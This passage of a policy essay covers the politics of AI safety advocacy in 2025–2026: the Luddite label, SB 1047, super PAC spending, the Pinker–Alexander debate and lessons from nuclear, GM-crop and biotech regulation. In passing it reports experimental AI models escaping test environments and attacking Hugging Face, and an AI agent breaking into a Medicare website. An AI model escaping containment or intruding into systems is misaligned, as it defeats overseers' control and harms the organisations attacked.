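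The biosafety rules are harder to judge. Cambridge has had no known outbreak from recombinant DNA, but neither have places with looser rules, and the danger was probably small to begin with. The ordinance did give residents a committee to complain to and companies clear requirements. That is a good reason to keep it, though the city had a different reason in 1977.

The evidence that nuclear regulation worked is better. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when the core at Three Mile Island melted. They have since run for about 4,500 more without another meltdown. Even if the earlier risk was only one meltdown in 1,500 reactor-years, three would have been expected in that time, and the chance of none would be about 5 per cent. Reactors have therefore probably become safer. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, but the utilities also set up their own inspection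 body in 1979 and operators gained experience, so the NRC's rules can't explain all of the improvement.

Its critics think those rules also stopped companies from building more reactors. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Camacho that the current overhaul is "an experiment to test the tech bros' theory" that overregulation was to blame. Lyman himself blames cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. If he is right, the country will have weaker oversight and still very few new reactors. But the experiment is flawed because the government is also subsidising reactors and technology companies are offering to buy their electricity. If construction picks up, supporters of the overhaul will credit the new rules, and it will be hard to tell whether the money alone would have been enough.

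## The charge against AI safety advocates

Years before any government had an AI safety law, critics were calling people Luddites for worrying about AI. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that later attacked the "techlash", gave its Luddite Award for 2015 to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had warned that AI could doom humanity. They included the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had just helped to found OpenAI. A year earlier the foundation had given the award to American states that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to drivers.

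WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* quotes the foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, as saying that neo-Luddites wanted a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". This accused them of opposing progress itself, and it was false. In January 2015 Hawking and Musk had signed an open letter asking for research on how to keep AI safe and useful, and Musk gave $10 million for the research. That July they signed another letter, asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Neither letter asked for a halt to technology in general.

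ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a reply from February 2016, called this kind of labelling "dishonest" and asked whether supporters of the treaty protecting the ozone layer were Luddites too. It agreed with the foundation that some alarms were bogus, including those about GM organisms, but said critics should point out the errors. It noted that hardly anyone had paid attention to the awards.

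### A manifesto and a veto

Many more people read the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". He listed the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and "existential risk" under the heading "The Enemy", though he added that his enemies were bad ideas rather than bad people.

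This is the argument about the victims of delay, but it leaves out the people AI might kill. Andreessen thought the chance of that was practically zero. In an essay that June, he had called the fear that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error" because, he argued, AI is not alive and wants nothing. If he is right, delay kills people for no benefit, but if he is wrong, those who oppose delay could themselves be accused of murder.

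In the same essay, Andreessen said worry about AI risk had become a cult. He also compared people who voiced this worry to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of the Prohibition era, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers got rich from the ban. In AI, he thought, the bootleggers were company bosses who wanted rules that would keep out competitors. Critics of AI safety advocates have used both ideas since.

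In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model. It would have required them to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue them if their failure to take care led to a disaster. Andreessen's firm, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Some opponents said that developers could go to prison if somebody misused their models, though the bill only made it perjury to lie to the state about safety, and Wiener later removed that provision. Others warned that companies would leave California, or that nobody would dare to release a model for public download. These were jeopardy arguments of the kind Albert Hirschman described, and legislators could check them against the bill's text.

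Poll results on the bill depended heavily on the wording. Pollsters for the California Chamber of Commerce told people that small start-ups might have to pay large fines, and only 28 per cent supported the bill. A poll for a group that backed the bill found 77 per cent in favour.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it covered models according to their size and cost rather than how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe to act, and a year later he signed a milder law that Wiener had also written. Insults probably had little influence on the veto, though the companies' lobbying may have had a good deal.

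### The charge reaches Washington

In his February 2025 speech in Paris, Vice-President J. D. Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that when a big company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In October, after one of Anthropic's founders wrote about being afraid of what the industry was building, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was scaring people to get rules passed that would protect it from competitors.

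Unlike "Luddite", this accusation can be tested. A rule designed to protect a large company should burden small ones, but the California law that Anthropic had just supported put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks could still reply that Anthropic hoped for stricter laws later.

By then opponents of regulation had a political organisation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections), started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. The network wanted light regulation and a single national law overriding state laws.

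The main target of the super PAC Leading the Future was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had co-written New York's safety law for large AI developers as a member of the State Assembly. Leading the Future said the law would "slow American progress" and help China. But some of its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that serves the immigration authorities, presumably because Democrats in Manhattan cared more about immigration than about slowing progress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), he told The Intercept that all the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

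### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of helping to train large models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." The public was already nervous because OpenAI had disclosed that experimental models had escaped from their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. That Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, who now runs his own AI company, made similar calls.

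Trump replied on Monday in six posts on his social network. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world was a hoax "even wilder" than the investigation of his links to Russia or "the Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", and said that slowing down would mean losing to China. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

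Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. Sacks and the other hosts of his podcast suggested that the alarm was a "psyop", a coordinated attempt to manipulate the public before the November elections. Mathur (2026) recounts in *P(doom)* that two days after Trump's posts, an X account linked to the Pentagon declared that "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and its donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety.

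Most of these attacks do not directly accuse safety advocates of opposing progress. "Hoax" means the danger is not real, "traitor" is an accusation of disloyalty, and the Pentagon-linked account complained about a philosophy. Trump came closest when he said that a slowdown would throw away America's lead. None of the attacks answers Coxon's question of whether companies could control the systems they were trying to build.

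The attacks also failed to keep that question out of government. By mid-October, a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, had met and commissioned a report on AI's risks, including loss of control over models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

### Counting the attacks

Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was behind the backlash. He runs the Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies to account, so he was studying his own opponents. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included:

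- calling effective altruism a "doomer cult"
- linking AI safety to the "woke left"
- criticising METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities
- arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

All nine had existed for a while before Coxon's resignation and became much more common right after it. Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen's firm, Sacks's podcast, Leading the Future or other groups that oppose regulation. Critics had accused safety groups of running a paid influence campaign, and he concluded that the description fit the critics just as well.

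The sudden increase does not show that anybody organised it. If all posts about AI safety rose tenfold that week, attacks would have risen tenfold too, even if every critic was acting alone. Johnston also chose accounts because they were attacking safety advocates, so their ties to industry can't show how common such ties are among critics. To show that, he would have needed a random sample of critical posts, and a similar sample from the other side for comparison. He did find heavy posting by people with no known link to the industry, including some on the left who think the companies are exaggerating the danger to advertise their products.

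The list also mixes insults with arguments. The claim that the threat of lawsuits will make AI companies careful, for example, may be wrong, but it is a serious point about policy. Johnston's evidence shows that people with a financial or political interest in avoiding regulation spread the insults widely. It does not show that they invented the insults or that their readers believed them.

### Pinker and Alexander

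The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has doubted predictions of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, made a much better case against the advocates. On 20 September Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger who worries about AI, said he was tired of Pinker "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs. He apologised for any offence but repeated that most stories of AI doom were preposterous, and said that attacking an idea was different from attacking a person. Alexander complained that Pinker had also promoted posts by people who did attack safety advocates personally, for example by saying they led "unconventional lifestyles".

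Pinker argues that people who predict doom think of intelligence as a substance that a machine can keep accumulating until it knows everything. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. An AI trying to design a deadly virus, for instance, would still need somebody to run slow laboratory tests.

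*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) replied that its argument was simpler than that: GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and nobody has given a good reason why they should stop just short of human ability. Alexander added that the AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, so it makes sense to call some models more intelligent overall. He also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022, AI models still had trouble with questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you add one to two, and Pinker doubted that larger versions would fix this. By autumn 2026, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

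Alexander clearly won this part of the exchange, since AI kept improving after Pinker had said it probably wouldn't. But a more intelligent machine would not necessarily want to kill anyone, and bad forecasts about AI's abilities don't settle whether it would. Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), begins with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everybody with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker dismissed probabilities of extinction by AI as "moods with decimal points", including Alexander's, which he noted was between one in five and one in three.

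He is right that nobody has measured this probability. But a government deciding whether to make companies test their models is acting on some estimate of the danger, even if nobody writes it down. As in the invented example of a two-year delay, Pinker and Alexander can disagree about the danger without either disliking technology. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Hollis Robbins observed that both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and don't want to ban it.

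Other critics accepted that AI was dangerous but thought the advocates were worried about the wrong thing. After an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, Zack Korman argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) that the real problem was ordinary bad security, and that the companies' obsession with a future "machine god" was making it worse. This is a perversity argument, and it gives the companies something specific to fix. It is also compatible with worrying about future AI, since a company that can't keep today's agents out of a government website is unlikely to be able to contain a more capable one.

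### Who pays for the warnings

Critics often ask, reasonably, who funds AI safety groups. A large share of the money for AI safety research has come from a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*. By Gage's count, super PACs that favoured stricter rules or opposed the AI industry spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, while those that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million. It is therefore out of date to describe AI safety advocates as penniless researchers facing a rich industry.

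In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan told the history of the rationalists, the online community from which many AI safety researchers came, including its abusive offshoots and its route into government. Duncan thought this history mattered because former members were now asking the public to trust them. Most people can't test an AI model themselves, just as they can't inspect a nuclear reactor, so they have good reason to ask who the testers are and who pays them. But scandals in a California community don't show whether companies can control their models.

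The suspicion also applies to the other side. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, their executives and their investors, including both Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander disputed the theory that the warnings serve AI companies. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. Over half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer the survey, and people who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. Still, the results are hard to explain as a plot by a few firms. Alexander also pointed out that the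 heads of AI companies were giving these warnings before they had companies. The Luddite Award supports this point, since Musk won it for warnings he gave long before he ran an AI company.

### Enemies of progress or salesmen?

It is hard to accuse the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI of hating AI, yet they have called for companies to pace development. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already endorsed the idea in July. Trump seemed puzzled and asked why firms would want rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

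A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but it keeps its place if they slow down too. So a chief executive who is sincerely frightened would ask for a general slowdown, and so would one who is ahead and wants to stay there. The same executive might even have both motives, and so be both a Baptist and a bootlegger in Andreessen's terms. The request alone doesn't show why the executive is making it. The company's response if its rivals refuse to slow down would be better evidence.

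The British science writer Philip Ball attacked the warnings from the opposite direction to Trump, arguing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He thinks Silicon Valley has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that the warnings make those men look even more important. He was dismayed that journalists assumed the people who make a technology know best, and so hardly questioned Coxon and Hubinger.

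Trump accused safety advocates of trying to sabotage the AI industry, while Ball accused them of repeating its advertising. Share prices fell as the warnings spread, which suggests that investors did not take them as advertising, though one bad week proves little. Ball's complaint about expertise is stronger, because knowing how to train a large model did not make Coxon an authority on whether governments would react in time or whether an army could switch the model off. Geoffrey Hinton is harder for Ball to explain, since he won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers, and thought Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

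Ball's argument can also lead to a demand for strict regulation. Someone who believes the companies exaggerate their own genius may want inspectors to look at what the products do now, such as mislead customers or use up electricity.

### What voters did

Leading the Future did badly in the elections on 3 November. It put most of its general election money into safe seats and lost all three competitive races it entered. In the largest, for a Senate seat in South Carolina, committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Hashim and Irwin had reported in October that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. By Stan's account the network had just over $20 million left, and Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

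The table uses Gage's summary of the results.

| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light regulation, one national law | Lost all three competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules for leading developers | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Less political power for AI companies | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

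Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, which explains most of the results in the table. Leading the Future's three losing candidates were Republicans, and so were Public First's. Those gains can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance had opposed. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed his bill. San Francisco would have elected a Democrat anyway, but being called a danger to the local industry evidently hadn't ended Wiener's career.

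Critics of regulation sometimes campaigned on issues other than progress. In Kansas, a pro-AI group bought an advertisement warning that left-wing politicians would regulate AI "for their benefit", according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The Republican senator the group supported lost.

How much voters seemed to care about AI depended on how pollsters asked. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But when *The New York Times* and Siena asked people in October to name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The two results are compatible, because people who voted mainly on the cost of living could still agree, when a pollster mentioned data centres, that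 their electricity bills were a major factor.

Votes against data centres are therefore also poor evidence that people fear extinction. In 40 of 41 local ballot measures, voters chose to ban, halt or restrict data centres. Brian Merchant, the historian of the Luddites, celebrated the result in *A generative election* (2026). Many of these voters were probably thinking about noise, water and electricity.

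Americans had been growing more worried about AI for years before Coxon resigned. The Pew Research Center found that the share who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Johnston cites polling by the firm Blue Rose Research which suggests that after the resignation, AI gained more importance for the public in a single week than in the whole previous year. If the insults that followed were meant to make people stop thinking about AI, the public was already paying attention by then.

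### New Luddites

Some opponents of AI no longer object to being called Luddites. *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (Stening, 2026) notes that *The Wall Street Journal* declared 2026 "Hot Luddite Summer". Teenagers in New York had already founded a Luddite Club for people who wanted to spend less time on their phones. The name hardly insults the club's members, but its popularity may make it easier to apply to a researcher who only wants companies to test their models before release and who probably uses AI all day.

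Violence would do far more damage. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI, a protest group that said it was committed to non-violence. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) partly blamed the industry's enthusiasts for this kind of extremism, because people who keep hearing that AI is inevitable and will upend their lives may become desperate.

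In the experiments on activists, radicals slightly helped a moderate group, but participants could see that the two groups were separate. After a real attack, critics would have a strong incentive to treat a bomber and a professor who signed an open letter as members of one movement. Even if the professor condemned the attack immediately, they might still have to spend the next interview talking about the bomber instead of AI.

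## What the four cases can and cannot tell AI safety advocates

Both sides of the AI debate use older disputes as evidence. People who think the warnings are exaggerated cite Golden Rice and Germany's closed reactors. AI safety advocates prefer to cite the biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974 and still got to do their research. But we can learn more from these disputes about how governments respond to warnings than about whether the warnings about AI are right. For example, engineered *E. coli* turned out to be harmless, but that isn't evidence that companies can control a more capable AI model.

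The older cases are more useful for deciding how to present AI safety and for guessing how long new rules will last. Even for these purposes, their usefulness depends on how closely AI resembles the earlier technologies.

### How similar is AI?

| | Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Nuclear power, 1970s–80s | GM crops, 1990s | Social media, 2010s–20s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Biologists in the field | Local residents, some engineers and scientists | Campaigners, a few scientists | Parents, psychologists, a former employee | AI researchers, company heads, campaigners |
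| Who stood to profit | Few companies yet | Utilities, reactor makers | Seed companies, American farmers | Platforms | AI companies, their investors |
| Visible harm | None | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | None from eating the crops | Some teenagers' deaths; average effect disputed | Test models that escaped and attacked other systems; no catastrophe |
| Existing users | A few laboratories | Anyone with electricity | Shoppers, often unknowingly | Billions | More than a billion |
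| Rivalry between states | Little | Some, over energy supplies | A trade dispute | Some, over European rules | Intense, between America and China |

AI most resembles recombinant DNA in that many of the people who raised the alarm could do the dangerous work themselves, so it was hard to call them ignorant of the science. But the biologists could settle many of their doubts within a few years, while AI researchers worry mostly about models that nobody has built. Good test results for this year's model are weak evidence about a more capable one next year, so an advocate can't honestly promise to drop the warning after one successful round of tests. Critics may see this as closed-minded, but advocates can answer them by saying in advance what results would satisfy them for each new model.

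The biologists could also stop more easily than AI companies can. Few companies had invested in gene splicing in 1974, and most of the research depended on government grants. AI companies get their money from customers and from investors who expect them to stay ahead of competitors.

AI would be harder to give up than GM soya, because people who use it every day would notice if they lost it. But safety rules would not necessarily take it away from them. Makrehchi (2025) observes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that new computing technologies spread quickly among users while production stays concentrated. A rule about training the next model would bind a few companies and let everyone else keep the models they already have.

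The biggest difference between AI and the four cases is rivalry between states. A French minister could block GM maize without worrying that another country would gain a military advantage by growing it. Opponents of limits on AI can argue that a pause would help China. Safety advocates need an answer to that argument, and none of the four cases provides one.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

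Scholars who want a precedent for this rivalry usually turn to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often note that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is software that is easy to copy and hide, and that private companies lead its development. They also often note that there has been no AI disaster like Hiroshima to make rival governments agree about the danger.

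These differences make an AI treaty hard to verify. An inspector can measure a stock of uranium but can't easily tell what a secret program can do. Several of the scholars therefore want governments to track advanced chips, which are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and controlling them does little good once somebody has published a finished model.

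Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful because it gives scholars ready-made ideas about deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and shows governments what to avoid. One example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviewed, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to object to any AI agreement that would make one country's lead permanent.

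This defence makes the comparison almost impossible to refute, because a nuclear policy then offers a lesson whether or not it would work for AI. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so scholars who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach were unlikely to be in the sample. The review does report more basic limits. Nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise, and the world has been through the invention of nuclear weapons only once.

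Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, warn of an "analogy trap", in which officials treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure because they already have rules for those. They accept that people normally learn by analogy, but think the borrowed category hides the features of AI that don't fit it. For example, someone who thinks of AI as the next social media will ask how old its users should be. That question doesn't help with a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory.

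### What protest achieved

In 2023 a researcher who had joined several AI protests investigated whether protesters could bring about an American pause in AI development within about five years. The researcher chose Europe's halt on new GM crops as the main precedent because campaigners had won it against powerful companies without a disaster to point to. After 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, the researcher concluded that small protests had been enough because the campaigners had allies in government. They had also been lucky with events such as mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which alarmed people although neither involved GM crops.

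A second, wider study by the same researcher covered six kinds of technology, with two to four hours of research on each case. It estimated how much protest had raised the chance of each outcome:

- by 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's halt on GM crops
- by 10 to 30 points for Germany's nuclear phase-out
- by 5 to 25 points for the bans in the late 1970s on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

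These are one person's guesses. The original definition assumed protest had made each outcome certain, which exaggerated its effect, and the researcher changed it after a reader pointed this out. The researcher also looked for cases where somebody had restrained a technology, so the study can't show how often protest fails. A campaign can also be effective without being right. Another reader objected that most plant scientists think Europe's rules on GM crops were a mistake. AI safety advocates who copy the campaign against GM crops would be copying the one most accurately called anti-progress.

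Several of the premises are now out of date. The researcher thought that AI companies spent less on lobbying than biotechnology companies had around 2000. American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. The AI industry's political donations now exceed that amount, though some of the money supports safety rules.

The researcher also noted that no single event had yet turned the public against AI, and suggested that one might come, such as a strike by safety researchers or an attempt by an AI to hack a data centre. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came close to the first, and the attack by OpenAI's test models came close to the second. The researcher did not expect American states to compete to pass the strictest rules, but states have since passed three safety laws for the largest developers.

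In 2023 the main obstacle to a pause was that it had no political allies, and that has only partly changed. Senators have discussed letting the government block unsafe models, and the heads of leading companies have called for a slower pace, but no major government wants a halt. The researcher had thought America could impose a pause alone because it controlled the supply of advanced chips. By late 2026 the best Chinese models that anyone can download were only months behind the leading American ones, so a long American pause would be harder to defend.

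### Safety as a condition of progress

Advocates can avoid sounding like enemies of progress by saying that AI will bring its benefits only if it is safe. Politicians already talk this way. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes his promise that the bill would prevent catastrophes and keep America "the global leader in AI".

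The best historical support comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its stricter rules did not keep biotechnology companies away, though the rules may not have attracted them either.

People who want looser rules can use this frame just as well, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new promise of "enabling" nuclear technology shows. Advocates who use it also risk suggesting that safety never slows anything down. If a model fails its tests and nobody can fix it for three years, they will have to admit that safety sometimes causes delays.

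### Protecting children or workers

The social media dispute is strong evidence that politicians find it hard to oppose protecting children. Almost every senator voted for the Kids Online Safety Act, and even the White House makes an exception for children in its campaign against state AI laws. The White House proposal would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws that protect children, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

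But a law about child safety can take the place of a law about catastrophes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session due before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

Advocates who defend workers will find it harder to avoid being called Luddites, because the original Luddites were workers defending their pay. The researcher who studied protest nevertheless thought artists would make good allies, since they were already suing AI companies for using their work. Critics would then say, correctly, that the artists were protecting their incomes, but that wouldn't make the artists' claims false.

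### Making companies answer

Accountability has the broadest historical support of the four frames. It displaced the progress frame in arguments about nuclear power and social media, and many Europeans in the discussion groups on GM crops asked for accountability. The study of GM protests also recommended this frame, advising AI protesters to name the companies responsible instead of blaming an impersonal AI race.

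However, advocates who campaign against AI companies could lose some of their best witnesses. GM campaigners had few allies at Monsanto to lose, but many of the people most worried about AI work for the companies that build it. Critics may also call advocates anti-business instead of anti-technology.

The more serious weakness is that accountability often comes after the harm. For example, Hatz notes that liability rules for nuclear reactors often cap what the operator has to pay and bring in insurers or the government for the rest. A company can't fully compensate the victims of a very large disaster, and if the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate. Audits before release avoid this problem, as long as somebody can act on a bad result.

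### A halt

The 1974 pause on gene splicing is the best precedent for a halt because it covered only certain experiments and led within a year to a meeting on what to do next.

A halt to AI development would be much harder to arrange. Rival companies and governments would have to stop together and be able to check on each other. Opponents could point to the state bans on nuclear plants as evidence that a halt would become permanent. Demanding a halt is also more likely to get advocates labelled anti-progress than their other demands are. In the experiments on activists, a group that wanted abolition had much less support than one that wanted reform.

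Asking for a halt may still help more moderate advocates. The researcher who studied protest pointed out that the climate group Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025, and that the government then adopted a target of 2050. The government might have adopted that target without the group's demand.

### What it costs to avoid the label

Suppose testers find that an unreleased model can guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus, and nobody knows how to stop the model from doing this. A child-safety law would do nothing. An accountability law might lead to a fine after somebody had used the virus. A law that made safety a condition of release would keep the model from the public, but only a halt would keep the company from using it to build the next one.

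An advocate who has spent years assuring people that nobody wants to stop AI would find it hard to ask for a halt later, and opponents would quote the assurances. Moderate advocates can still be called enemies of progress, as Rachel Carson was.

Advocates who want only tests and audits lose little by leaving a halt out of their case. Those who think a halt may become necessary would probably do better to say so early and name the test result that would justify it. This is an inference from the 1974 pause, which had limits and an obvious next step. These advocates would lose some support now, but a company can at least try to meet a stated condition, and a critic has to explain what is wrong with it.

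### How long the new rules may last

Most of the AI measures have only just begun to apply, so the last column of the table is inference. It is based mainly on the older rules that survived, which were either cheap to follow or ones that officials could adjust without a political fight.

| Measure | What it does | Burden so far | Main threat | Will it last ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Requires published safety plans and incident reports, protects whistleblowers | Light | Pre-emption | Probably, if Congress leaves it alone |
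| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Requires published safety plans and faster incident reports | Light | Pre-emption | Probably, if Congress leaves it alone |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Adds yearly independent audits | Moderate | Pre-emption before the audits start | Uncertain |
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Lets the Commission evaluate models, restrict sales and fine companies | Potentially heavy | Weak enforcement | Probably, at least on paper |
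| White House accord, September 2026 | Commits companies to safety teams and outside auditors | Light | A change of mind by a company or president | Probably not |

The state laws are light partly because the stricter bills failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the states had passed modest laws that matched what companies already did. Such laws give companies little reason to fight, but they may also achieve little. Illinois requires more than that. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes its law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, and an audit can uncover information that a company would rather not publish.

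A law can also become outdated while it is still in force. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but better methods may let companies build equally dangerous models with fewer. A state department must recommend updates to the law every year, the kind of flexibility that helped the NIH guidelines survive, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

### The threat from Congress

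Federal pre-emption could end all three state laws at once. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes three tactics the Trump administration has used: trying to get Congress to override state laws, ordering federal agencies to challenge them, and pressuring Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

The first attempts to block state AI laws went badly. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* reported that technology companies had apparently failed to get pre-emption into a defence bill. An executive order that month told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress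 With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

Supporters of pre-emption have since combined it with safety rules, which makes it harder for safety advocates to reject. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI but not those on using it. A guide from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) says the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-generated images. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the wording could also override the California, New York and Illinois safety laws.

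The draft's safety rules closely follow those three laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so the largest companies would keep many of the same duties. But states could not add new duties for three years, even if models became more dangerous. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged that the draft would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

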